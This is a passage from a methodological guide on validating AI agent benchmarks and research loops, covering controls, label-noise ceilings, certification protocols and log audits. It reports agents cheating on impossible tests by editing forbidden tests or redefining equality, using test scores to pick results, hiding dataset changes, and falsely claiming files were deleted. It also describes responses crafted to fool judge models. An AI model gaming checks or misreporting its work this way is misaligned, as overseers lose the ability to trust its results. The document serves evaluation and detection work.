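Published benchmarks have failed the simplest of these tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task that is meant to require looking up information and interpreting ticket rules, but an agent that returns nothing passes. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, because a grader that checks only the final state can't distinguish a correct refusal from no work at all. If 30 of 100 tasks have this flaw, an agent can score 30% by doing nothing. Reporting the do-nothing score next to every other score would make this obvious.

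Judge models have a similar weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same response to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares two systems' answers, the null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers designed the response to fool the judge, so an ordinary constant answer such as "I don't know" would probably do much worse. Newer judges may also resist these responses. But the result shows that teams should include controls designed to fool the judge, because a judge that rejects blank answers may still accept a carefully chosen irrelevant one.

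In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used empty and mismatched work to check two judges. They studied how much an idea's measured success depends on the particular program that implements it. Agents wrote programs to carry out a machine learning technique described on a card. One language model then judged each program under two different prompts, without seeing any scores, to decide whether the program used that technique.

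As controls, the researchers submitted patches that changed nothing and programs paired with the wrong card, with 96 of each in the first round and 144 of each in the follow-up. As expected, every empty patch received the label "invalid" and every mismatched program received the label "drift".

These are good results, but both kinds of control contain gross errors. The two judgments also agreed on more than 97% of ordinary programs, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both came from one model and share its blind spots. One program was judged faithful both times, then crashed because its scoring function accepted the wrong inputs. The researchers separately checked whether programs ran, so this fault didn't get through, but it suggests that the judges could miss small coding errors. The controls don't measure how often that happens. The team would need to plant small errors of the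 same kind to find out, such as a reversed sign or a step applied to the wrong column.

Teams should run these controls even if their agents appear honest. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited the AutoLab benchmark and found 24 tasks with shortcuts that could earn credit without the intended ability. Several agents solved such tasks properly anyway, but later agents could still use the shortcuts. In 19 of the 24 tasks, the shortcuts came from failures to isolate hidden information or from faults in the evaluation pipeline. Teams can test for both without running an agent.

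### How many controls to run

A perfect record on a few controls proves little. Suppose a grader wrongly gives credit to a share p of all empty submissions. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record with probability α is therefore

p_upper = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, this is an upper bound at 95% confidence.

| Controls, all with the correct verdict | Upper bound on the error rate |
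|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 controls, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. The formula also works for positive controls, where α^(1/n) is a lower bound on sensitivity. If a grader catches all 59 planted faults, the lower bound on its sensitivity to faults like those is about 95%.

For the 240 mismatched programs in Ning and colleagues' two rounds, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of missed mismatches. The real uncertainty is larger because the controls came from only 18 tasks, 12 of which appeared in both rounds. Similar controls provide less information than the same number of independent ones, as do related test tasks in a holdout.

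A grader is less likely to get every control right as the number of controls grows. One with a 1% error rate will make at least one mistake on 100 controls about 63% of the time. The team should decide beforehand what error rate it can accept, and should look for the cause of a single mistake before deciding whether to replace the grader.

### Running the loop where there is nothing to find

Even if the evaluator passes all these tests, the loop can still produce false discoveries through the luck and adaptive reuse described earlier. A team can measure this by running the entire loop on data that contains no real effect.

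The usual method is to shuffle the labels. In a dataset of patients and diagnoses, the team randomly reassigns the diagnoses among the patients. The number of cases of each disease stays the same, but the patients' records can no longer predict the diagnoses. The team then runs the loop as it would on real data, with the same number of rounds and decision rule, and counts how often the loop reports a discovery. Each run needs a new shuffle and an agent with no memory of the other runs.

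Suppose the decision rule is supposed to give a false discovery 5% of the time, and 8 of 40 shuffled runs report one. The expected number is 2. The chance of 8 or more is the sum of the binomial probabilities

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 40

which is about 0.0007. The rule's error rate is therefore almost certainly above 5%, and the best estimate is 20%. Forty runs can't confirm that a rule works as precisely as they can show that it doesn't. Even if only 2 runs reported a discovery, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

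Shuffled runs also measure how much the search inflates its visible score, since any gain on shuffled data is spurious. The inflation is probably smaller on the real task, because picking the best of many candidates inflates the score less when their scores vary less by chance. On 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.6 points for a classifier that guesses at random and 0.9 points for one that is 90% accurate.

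A score above chance on the hidden portion of the shuffled data means the hidden labels have leaked. For example, the pipeline might pick the input variables that best match the labels across the whole dataset before splitting it. Shuffling won't reveal contamination, though, because memorizing the original labels doesn't help a language model predict the shuffled ones.

Comparing a system with itself takes less work. The team submits copies of the current version as new candidates and counts how many are promoted. If a loop promotes the best of eight candidates whenever it beats the current version, a copy will win eight rounds out of nine on average, provided all nine scores contain fresh, independent noise, because each score is equally likely to be the highest. A rule with a 5% error rate should promote a copy in about 5% of rounds. Copies of a deterministic system will tie, so the team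 has to vary the random seed. To test a judge model, the team can present the same answer as both options. If the judge consistently picks the first option, it is biased toward that position.

The loop also needs positive controls. A team can worsen the starting program in a known way, for example by setting the learning rate far too low, and check that the loop finds and promotes the fix.

### Tasks that no one can pass honestly

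Another kind of false success occurs when a coding agent passes the tests without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a negative control for this by altering the tests of two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. One method changes a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 when it should return 2. The other keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. The agents were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

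A language model wrote the altered tests, so the researchers checked them with further controls. On SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, they ran each altered test suite against the original solution and an empty change, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the single-answer alterations and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because the original solution or the empty change passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't do the same for the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, because it has no standard solutions.

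OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. These models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

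On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report any flawed test. Scores on the original benchmarks did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the prompts, so they would not have revealed the change. On SWE-bench, where the researchers already used a strict prompt, letting the agent withdraw and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

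Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but did not prevent the other tricks. These findings support keeping correct answers out of failure reports, as in the Quran-recitation study, but they also show that doing so can lower honest performance.

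The word "cheating" fits some of these results better than others. The loosest prompt told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that passed the tests was still following one of its two instructions. When the tests were hidden, agents rarely passed, and most of those passes seemed to come from programs written to tolerate unexpected inputs. An agent that cheats when it can't succeed honestly may not cheat when it can, so the rate on impossible tasks isn't an estimate of how many passes on ordinary tasks are fake.

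For a research loop, the change in the pass rate on impossible tasks is probably more useful than its level. Suppose a policy passes 3 of 100 impossible tasks before the search and 12 of 100 new ones afterwards. The increase is about 2.5 standard errors, which suggests that the search has favoured changes that exploit the tests. The team must keep these results out of the score that steers the loop, or the loop will reward the policy for passing impossible tasks.

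### Setting a ceiling with label noise

Shuffled data leaves a system with nothing to learn, and a capable agent may notice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a less conspicuous method, which is to flip only some of the labels. If a random 20% of the test labels are wrong, a system that has learned the true rule perfectly will score about 80%. In general, a system that is right on a share a of the clean labels has an expected score of

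a(1 − x) + (1 − a)x

when a share x of the labels is flipped. For any x below one half, this is highest at a = 1, where it equals 1 − x. No honest method can predict which labels the researchers flipped, so a score well above the ceiling means that something is wrong.

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write a paper about it. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on memorized answers. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. There were 20,000 examples for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. In some runs the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in all three sets, and in others only in the validation and test sets. A system that applied the rule perfectly would therefore score 80% or 70%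 on the test. The researchers gave the systems that score as the best known result, without mentioning the flipped labels.

Across 20 runs, Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% against a limit of 70%. Its code tested the method on only part of the data, and a 1-point excess on a small subset could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs. One excess was 0.3 points, less than the standard error of 0.4 points for 10,000 examples. The other four runs reported scores between 97% and 100%.

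Luo and colleagues designed the experiment to catch systems that look at the test labels, but they found no sign of this in either system. In all five runs, however, The AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or generated its own, and the final papers sometimes omitted this. The control therefore revealed a fault that the researchers hadn't anticipated, and they had to read the code to identify it.

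The ceiling is a weak test for a system that performs badly. If a system's honest score is s and it copies a share c of the test labels, its score rises to s + c(1 − s). A system that would honestly score 79% crosses an 80% ceiling after copying about 5% of the labels, while one that scores 50% by guessing at random has to copy 60%. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, so substantial leakage could have gone undetected in them. In another run, the system replaced the dataset with its own and scored 66% against a ceiling of 70%, so the test could not catch the replacement. Even with a perfect test, finding no peeking in 20 runs of a system would be consistent with that system peeking in up to 14% of runs.

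The same researchers used another control to check whether test results influenced which experiments the systems chose to continue. For each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that had the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A selection step that ignores test results would choose the same experiment as before.

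Both systems changed their choices when the test scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but it did so 49% of the time once that experiment had the best test score. Neither system had copied any test labels in the noise experiment, yet both were using the test set to guide their search, which made it part of the visible set.

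The order in which benchmarks are listed shouldn't affect which ones a system chooses either. When the researchers asked Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 benchmarks, listed in random order, it chose the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would give those four about once in 4,845 runs.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A research agent may report a good result that did not come from its experiments. The model might already have known the answer, or any competent agent might have guessed it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol to check for this. The protocol has three stages, called gates, and requires teams to register the task, budget, thresholds and statistical tests before the agent starts.

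Gate 1 tests whether the result is useful. The team freezes the agent's final output and scores it on sealed data. The lower confidence bound on its improvement over a baseline must exceed a minimum set in advance.

Gate 2 is a negative control. Fresh agents with the same model, tools and budget try to reach the same score, within a small tolerance, by any valid method. They receive all the information the original agent started with and every web page it read, but not its experimental history or any new measurements. If even one of them succeeds, the claim fails, because the experiments weren't necessary. If none succeeds, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on how often a fresh agent would succeed. The four main audits each used 96 attempts and a stricter α of 0.01, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.68%, below the registered limit of 5%. The gate also requires positive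 controls to confirm that the fresh agents can work properly in this setting. A result that passes Gates 1 and 2 earns a grade called Core.

Gate 3 tests whether the feedback from experiments helped. Pairs of agents start from the same saved point. One receives true measurements, and the other receives neutral messages that contain no useful information. The difference in success rates has to exceed a registered margin. The wording of a neutral message might itself help or hinder an agent, so the team also compares two neutral messages on problems the agent can solve without feedback. The success rates with those two messages have to be nearly equal. Passing everything earns the grade "Evidence".

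Two audits used real datasets, one on the resistance of yacht hulls and one on radar signals from the ionosphere. In each, the agent saw how well two of 16 machine learning pipelines performed, could measure eight more, and had to predict the remaining six. The score measured how accurately the completed table of results showed the effect of each design choice. The other two audits were controlled tests, one on speeding up a database and one on a simulated chemical catalyst.

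| Audit | Original score | Score needed to match it | Best of 96 fresh agents | Successes with true feedback | Successes with neutral feedback | Effect of feedback, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| Ionosphere | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
| Database | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
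| Catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0.64 to 1.00 |

All four passed Core, with no recoveries in 96 attempts. The database and catalyst audits also passed Evidence, though the database audit passed only after the researchers corrected an error in the checking program and reran it on the saved records. The protocol did reject a claim in a separate development test on packing items under several limits, where a fresh agent slightly beat the original result without the original experiments.

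The two audits on real data were inconclusive on Evidence. For the yacht data, the interval for the effect of feedback included zero, and the comparison of neutral messages was incomplete because one agent had altered a protected file during it. For the ionosphere data, the effect of feedback was probably real, but its lower bound was 0.09, below the required 0.30. The comparison of neutral messages also failed to show that they were equivalent, because its interval of −0.095 to 0.129 extended beyond the allowed range of −0.10 to 0.10.

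That second failure occurred because the results differed in one of 60 pairs. With no differences, the interval would have been about −0.095 to 0.095, so under this design one differing pair was enough to cause a failure. Thirty pairs are also too few to measure the effect of feedback well. In the ionosphere audit, success rates differed by 53 percentage points, and the result was still inconclusive. Teams that use this protocol should calculate beforehand how many pairs they need.

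The Core results on real data are less impressive than the figure of 0 out of 96 makes them look. The evaluator inserted the original agent's eight measurements directly into its table, and the fresh agents had none, so it isn't surprising that they did worse. Those measurements, with a simple average in the other six entries, would have scored 0.299 on the yacht data and 0.426 on the ionosphere data. The original agent's predictions accounted for the rest of its score, so it did more than collect data.

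The positive controls for these two audits were also very easy. Each agent had to copy a marker from a file and submit it, and all 45 did so in both audits. This confirms that the agents could read and write files, but not that they could have found a solution if one was within reach. The catalyst audit used a better control, in which the agents received complete measurements for a new reaction and had to submit the best recipe.

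A bound of 4.68% also doesn't rule out rare successes. If a fresh agent would match the result 1% of the time, 96 attempts would have only a 62% chance of including at least one success. And the protocol won't necessarily expose an agent that used experimental feedback to find a flaw in the grader, since agents without that feedback would probably miss the flaw and the sealed test would have the same flaw.

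The authors ran all the audits themselves. None has a formal certificate, which the protocol allows only if an independent authority approves the registration, holds the sealed test and countersigns the records. The database audit cost just $61 and the catalyst audit $54, but each agent session lasted only minutes. Repeating a days-long search 96 times would cost far more.

### Why controls wear out

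An error rate measured on controls applies only to faults like the ones in the controls. It's therefore best to plant faults that have occurred before, such as grader bugs from the project's own history or exploits from other benchmarks, and to add new exploits as the team discovers them. Faults nobody has thought of will still go undetected unless a general limit, such as the noise ceiling, exposes them.

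A policy may also recognize a control and behave better than usual. For example, it can detect that two tests contradict each other, or that no method does better than chance on shuffled data. This might partly explain why GPT-5 cheated less on contradictory tests than on tests with a single wrong answer, although the study doesn't establish the cause. To check for this, a team can ask a separate model to pick out the controls from a mix of controls and ordinary tasks. If it does much better than chance, the policy probably could too.

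Models can recognize control tasks more easily when the tasks are used repeatedly. *ImpossibleBench* has been public since October 2025, so later models may have trained on its tasks. A research loop can cause the same problem faster if the team penalizes the policy for passing impossible tasks. The search will then favour policies that don't cheat on those tasks, and learning to identify the tasks may be easier than learning not to cheat at all.

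The team also uses up controls when it repairs a grader. Suppose a grader makes three mistakes on 59 controls, and the team fixes it and runs the same 59 again. Passing all of them no longer bounds the error rate at 5%, because the team adjusted the grader until it passed those cases. The team needs 59 new controls to establish that bound. A sensible approach is to split controls, like any other test data, into one set for finding and fixing faults and a sealed set for measuring what remains. A language model can produce new variations with little effort, as Zhong and colleagues showed, as long as someone checks them.

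New controls are also needed when the evaluation changes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends a fresh audit after any change to the task's software environment, the program that verifies answers, the harness or the scoring rule.

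## Auditing the execution logs

Holdouts and controls can show that a score is wrong, but rarely why. In the label-noise experiment, for example, Luo and colleagues had to read the code to find out why some scores were impossibly high. In a log audit, the auditor does this kind of reading systematically, searching the record of what the agent did for anything that stops its score from measuring the quality it should measure.

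### Judging research with and without its logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs help. They collected research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and assembled a set of 200 for each of four flaws: choosing unsuitably easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, reporting misleading metrics, and using test scores to decide which results to report. They labeled the projects by hand beforehand, and half the projects in each set had the flaw. Some flaws seldom or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them. To create a leak, for example, they edited a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match.

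A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the flaw. In one condition it received the finished paper, the task description and some rules for spotting the flaw. In the other it also received the logs and the code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
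| Test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. A paper can leave the flaw out. For example, when Agent Laboratory replaced its dataset in the label-noise experiment, the reason recorded in its log was faster prototyping, but the change did not appear in its paper.

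The improvement is convincing, although the paper seems to overstate its statistical significance. It reports a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for every flaw, but the number of benchmark-choice projects the model judged correctly rose from 115 to 145 out of 200, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 on the same test. The model always received the logs and the code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Flaws that researchers plant by hand may also be easier to find than those an agent introduces itself.

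### Whose intent counts

A team has to decide what counts as a violation before reading any logs. To judge whether a measurement is valid, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in late 2025 that it counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no explicit rule and was unaware of the violation. Whether a model respects the spirit of its user's instructions is a separate issue that matters for its behavior in real use.

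A coding agent asked to fix a bug may find the official fix in the project's version history. If nobody told it not to look there, using that fix may be exactly what a user would want, but its score then doesn't show whether it could have worked out the fix itself, which is what the evaluator wanted to know. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents looking up fixes this way. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found other agents looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks.

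An agent can earn its score fairly and still behave badly, for example by deleting a user's files while solving the task. The auditor should therefore record separately whether the score is valid and whether the agent broke an instruction.

Prompts for model auditors can easily blur the distinction between behavior worth flagging and an inflated score. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect reward hacking, uses a prompt that calls for the probability that the user would want the behavior flagged. Its definition of reward hacking also includes flattering an evaluator and deliberately doing badly. A high probability from that prompt is a reason to look at a run, but it doesn't establish that the score is inflated.

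### What to look for

| Sign | Evidence in the log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading held-out labels | A script opens or downloads a sealed file | The evaluator opened it to score a candidate |
| Editing the scoring code | The evaluator's hash changes | A person repaired a real bug |
| Hard-coded answers | The program contains values from the answer key | The values are category names or physical constants |
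| Undisclosed reruns | One configuration runs many times, and the report gives one result | The other runs crashed before producing a score |
| Selection by test score | The agent sees test scores before it chooses a version | A fixed rule made the choice from validation scores |
| Undisclosed changes to the data | The number of examples differs from the official dataset | A small trial preceded the full run |
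| Invented results | No output contains the reported figure | The figure is a correct average of several outputs |

*Aligning Autoresearch* adds two signs of gaming that are easy to miss: removing difficult examples from the evaluation, and deleting or duplicating runs to shift an average.

Agents do many of these things when the evaluation allows it. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to improve published scientific models. In a pilot study, they gave an agent the original code and data for 12 tasks and found severe gaming in five. The behaviors they list include reporting scores on a favorable part of the test set, inventing a new evaluation procedure, and claiming that valid model files had been deleted by accident. They note that this need not be malicious, because published code often lacks clear metric definitions or fixed data splits.

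Their auditor also looks for actions that an agent took and then reversed. An agent that opens the test labels, copies what it needs and restores the original files may leave a final program that looks normal.

### What to record

An auditor needs far more than the log of the winning run. At a minimum, the record should contain:

- every run that anyone started, with its outcome, including crashed and abandoned runs
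- the agent's complete instructions, tools and limits
- every command, with its output and any error message
- every file read, file change and network request, including those by scripts that the agent launched
- every call to the evaluator, with the input, the scoring rubric and the decision
- random seeds, and the versions of the model, code, data and software
- the reason each run ended, such as a submission, a time limit or a server failure

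Without the abandoned runs, nobody can count the attempts behind a result, and the luckiest of 20 runs looks like an ordinary success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend recording the grader's side of the exchange because graders vary and make mistakes. An auditor also needs to know the rules an agent was given to tell whether it broke them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that what the agent saw can be difficult to reconstruct, because its instructions may come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider.

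Error messages can reveal to a model that it is being evaluated. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written partly by staff of the UK and US government institutes for AI testing, gives the example of AgentHarm, a safety benchmark whose error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark" in it. Researchers noticed only later that this had revealed the evaluation to the model.

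Seeds and version numbers help repeat a training run, but they don't reliably reproduce the agent's own decisions. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) ran arithmetic questions twice under identical conditions, at the setting meant to remove randomness. The two runs of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, were both right or both wrong on only 398 of 432 questions. The log therefore has to store the model's output.

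The same study shows why the reason a run ended matters. On a set of chemistry questions, gpt-oss-20b seemed to score 52%. After the researchers excluded runs in which the server had mishandled the model's requests, it scored 97%.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's control

If an agent keeps its own log, the audit depends on the agent being audited to keep that log accurate. Zhong, Li and colleagues told their agents to copy their own session logs into the results folder after each iteration, and the auditor used those copies as its main evidence. Nothing suggests that any agent altered its log, but an alteration would have been hard to detect.

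The recorder is safer outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent works, at the point where the agent's commands and model calls pass through. The program that launches experiments should write an entry before each run begins, so that stopping a run early can't erase it. The agent shouldn't be able to change these entries or read logs from other runs. In the Quran-recitation study, one agent found another agent's unfinished solution while reading old records.

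A chain of hashes makes tampering visible. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

A change to entry 50 changes its hash, h₅₀, and every hash after it. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute the whole chain, so the recorder should regularly send the latest hash to the custodian of the holdout. The auditor recomputes the chain and checks it against the custodian's copies.

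Hashes protect existing entries but can't reveal an action that the recorder missed. To find such actions, the auditor needs a second source, such as the evaluator's own count of its calls or the bill for computing time. Suppose the log lists 40 training runs of 15 minutes each on one processor, but the computing cluster charged for 14 hours. The listed runs account for only 10 of those hours, so the other four need an explanation.

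### Choosing which logs to read

A loop that runs for weeks produces more text than a team can read. The team should read the logs most likely to contain problems, along with a random sample to estimate how common the problems are.

The targeted sample should include every promoted change and every result in the final report, since later work builds on them. Dubois and colleagues also suggest including runs that barely passed, runs that stopped near a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Another warning sign is an agent that solves hard tasks while failing easier ones.

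Gaming can also depend on the type of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ordinary instructions that didn't encourage cheating on 38 tasks. A model that read the full logs found gaming in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific program. A team with both kinds of task should probably spend most of its log-reading time on the open-ended ones.

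The random sample should include failures as well as successes, because graders can also be too strict. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that lowered the measured performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

If a team combines the two samples to estimate the overall rate of gaming, it has to weight them. Suppose it reads the logs of all 50 promoted runs and a random 100 of the other 950, and finds five gamed runs in the first group and two in the second. Each log in the random sample represents 9.5 runs, so the estimated total is 5 + 2 × 9.5, or 24 gamed runs in 1,000 (2.4%). Dividing the seven gamed runs by the 150 logs would give 4.7%, almost twice the weighted estimate.

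Dubois and colleagues suggest covering more logs by reading only the start and end of some of them. The end is probably the better place to look for gaming. In the 51 logs where Huang and colleagues could locate the first sign of gaming, its median position was 71% of the way through. But in 21 of those logs the gaming began before the final third, so reading only the last few pages would often miss where it started.

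### Rules, then a model, then a person

Fixed rules come first because running them on every log takes almost no computation. A rule can compare hashes, match file paths against a list of sealed files, search the code for values from the answer key, or check that every reported result has a matching run. Rules produce the same result every time, but they can miss anything in an unexpected form. Dubois and colleagues searched the logs of a security test for refusals using words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used other words. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, a rule parsed the calculation 200-142-16 as the numbers 200, −142 and −16, so it missed that the agent had reused an incorrect value of 142.

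Long logs also produce more false alarms. If a rule wrongly flags one command in 10,000, it will flag about 0.4% of honest runs with 40 commands and 33% of honest runs with 4,000. A team that compares flag rates between agents has to adjust for log length, or agents that run more commands will appear to cheat more often than they do.

Next, a language model reads the log along with the code and the task's rules. The auditor that Zhong, Li and colleagues used first works out the correct evaluation procedure from the original paper and code. It then reads the log in order and checks suspicious entries against the agent's program. For each finding, it must give the position in the log, quote the agent's reasoning, cite the code and rate the severity. *Aligning Autoresearch* numbers every command and has the model return only the numbers of those that carried out the hack, or an empty list if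 there was none, so a person can check the answer quickly. The detector in *RH-Detect* returns a probability, so a team can set the threshold according to how many flags it has time to check.

People make the final decision on runs flagged by automated log searches. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes this process in PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers. A judge program searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks runs that contain them for review and disqualification. In another benchmark, PostTrainBench, a model judge raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

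The human reviewer should also read a random sample of unflagged logs, since otherwise nobody will learn what the model missed. Ideally, the reviewer reaches a verdict before seeing the model's. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, one author reviewed 90 logs with the automatic labels visible and, for 67 of them, confirmed all the labels in one step.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a team audits 1,000 runs, of which 3% involve gaming. Its model auditor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 30 gamed runs, the auditor flags 27 and misses three. It also flags 5% of the 970 honest runs, or about 49. That makes about 76 flags, of which only 36% are right. In general, if a share π of runs is gamed, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate,

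share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The audit is still worth doing, because a person can find 27 of the 30 gamed runs by reading 76 logs instead of 1,000. But a team that acted on the flags without checking them would penalize more honest runs than gamed ones. The model that Luo and colleagues tested, with an overall sensitivity of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 30%, would raise more than 300 flags, and only about 7% of them would be right.

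Requiring a second auditor to agree can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 91% of the runs that both flagged would be gamed. The real figure would be lower, because models tend to misjudge the same runs.

How much confirmation a flag needs depends on its use. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for agents that delete databases. Such events are rare and easy to confirm, so the auditor should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. Disqualifying a result requires more care because it affects the agent's score and possibly the people who built it.

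A team can also work backwards from the flags to estimate how common gaming is. If a share q of all runs is flagged, then

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 7.55%, and the formula correctly returns 3%. But when gaming is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate were 7% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.7% of runs were gamed. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within 1 percentage point takes logs from about 1,800 honest runs, which few teams have.

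### Testing the auditor

Researchers can also test auditors with positive and negative controls. Zhong, Li and colleagues gave the five logs with known gaming from their pilot study to auditors from three model families: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every auditor flagged all five logs, and the researchers checked all 15 reports and found them accurate.

In the main experiment the agents had no access to the test data, and the auditor found no gaming in any run. The default auditor was a Claude model, as were two of the four agents, so the researchers checked whether it had been lenient. They had all three auditors examine 40 of the runs again, and none flagged any of them. The researchers also checked 15 of the clean reports by hand and agreed with each.

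These results are encouraging, but five positive controls are very few. By the formula for a perfect record in the previous section, catching five out of five gives a lower bound on sensitivity of only 55%. The three auditors all read the same logs, so their verdicts don't count as 15 independent tests. The pilot cases were also severe, so they give little evidence of how well auditors catch subtle ones. Agreement on the 40 apparently clean runs can't measure sensitivity, since the auditors would also agree if they all missed the same thing.

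Adeniji and colleagues tested simpler detectors and got worse results. Their agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong answer 15% of the time. One detector, meant to identify whether an agent had checked a result, counted any repeated calculation as a check. It matched the human reviewer's label on 67 of 81 logs, or 83%.

That figure is misleading, because the reviewer found real checks in only six of the 81 logs. A detector that always answered "no" would have matched 75 of the labels, or 93%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

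κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The detector reported a check in 16 logs but was right in only four of them. It counted repetition by agents stuck in a loop as a check. It also missed two cases in which an agent said that a result was wrong and explained why, but didn't redo the calculation.

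The researchers asked two more people to label 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing any other labels. On this question, the two agreed no better than the detector had agreed with the first reviewer (κ = 0.29). The detector's rule was crude, but the question was also vague. If two people can't agree on what counts as checking a result, using a more capable model won't resolve the disagreement. A team should have at least two people label the same logs independently before it attributes a disagreement to the auditor.

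Revising a detector can change the results even when the agents haven't changed. After Adeniji and colleagues improved the rule that traced wrong values through a log, undecided cases for one model fell from 56 to 6 of 155 on the same logs. They recommend storing each label with the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that log, whether the run was cut short, and any human correction alongside the original label. The detector's version should be stored too, because figures from two versions aren't comparable.

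### Scattered evidence

An auditor can miss information even in a complete log. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared the records of three research systems that had built programs to classify variable stars. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They asked a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the claims against the system's records and identify the altered ones, and repeated the test with different sets of alterations.

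The researchers scored the auditor by its F1, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of errors it found. With the records of DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, the auditor scored 0.965 out of 1. Given only the report, it scored 0.268, which is lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

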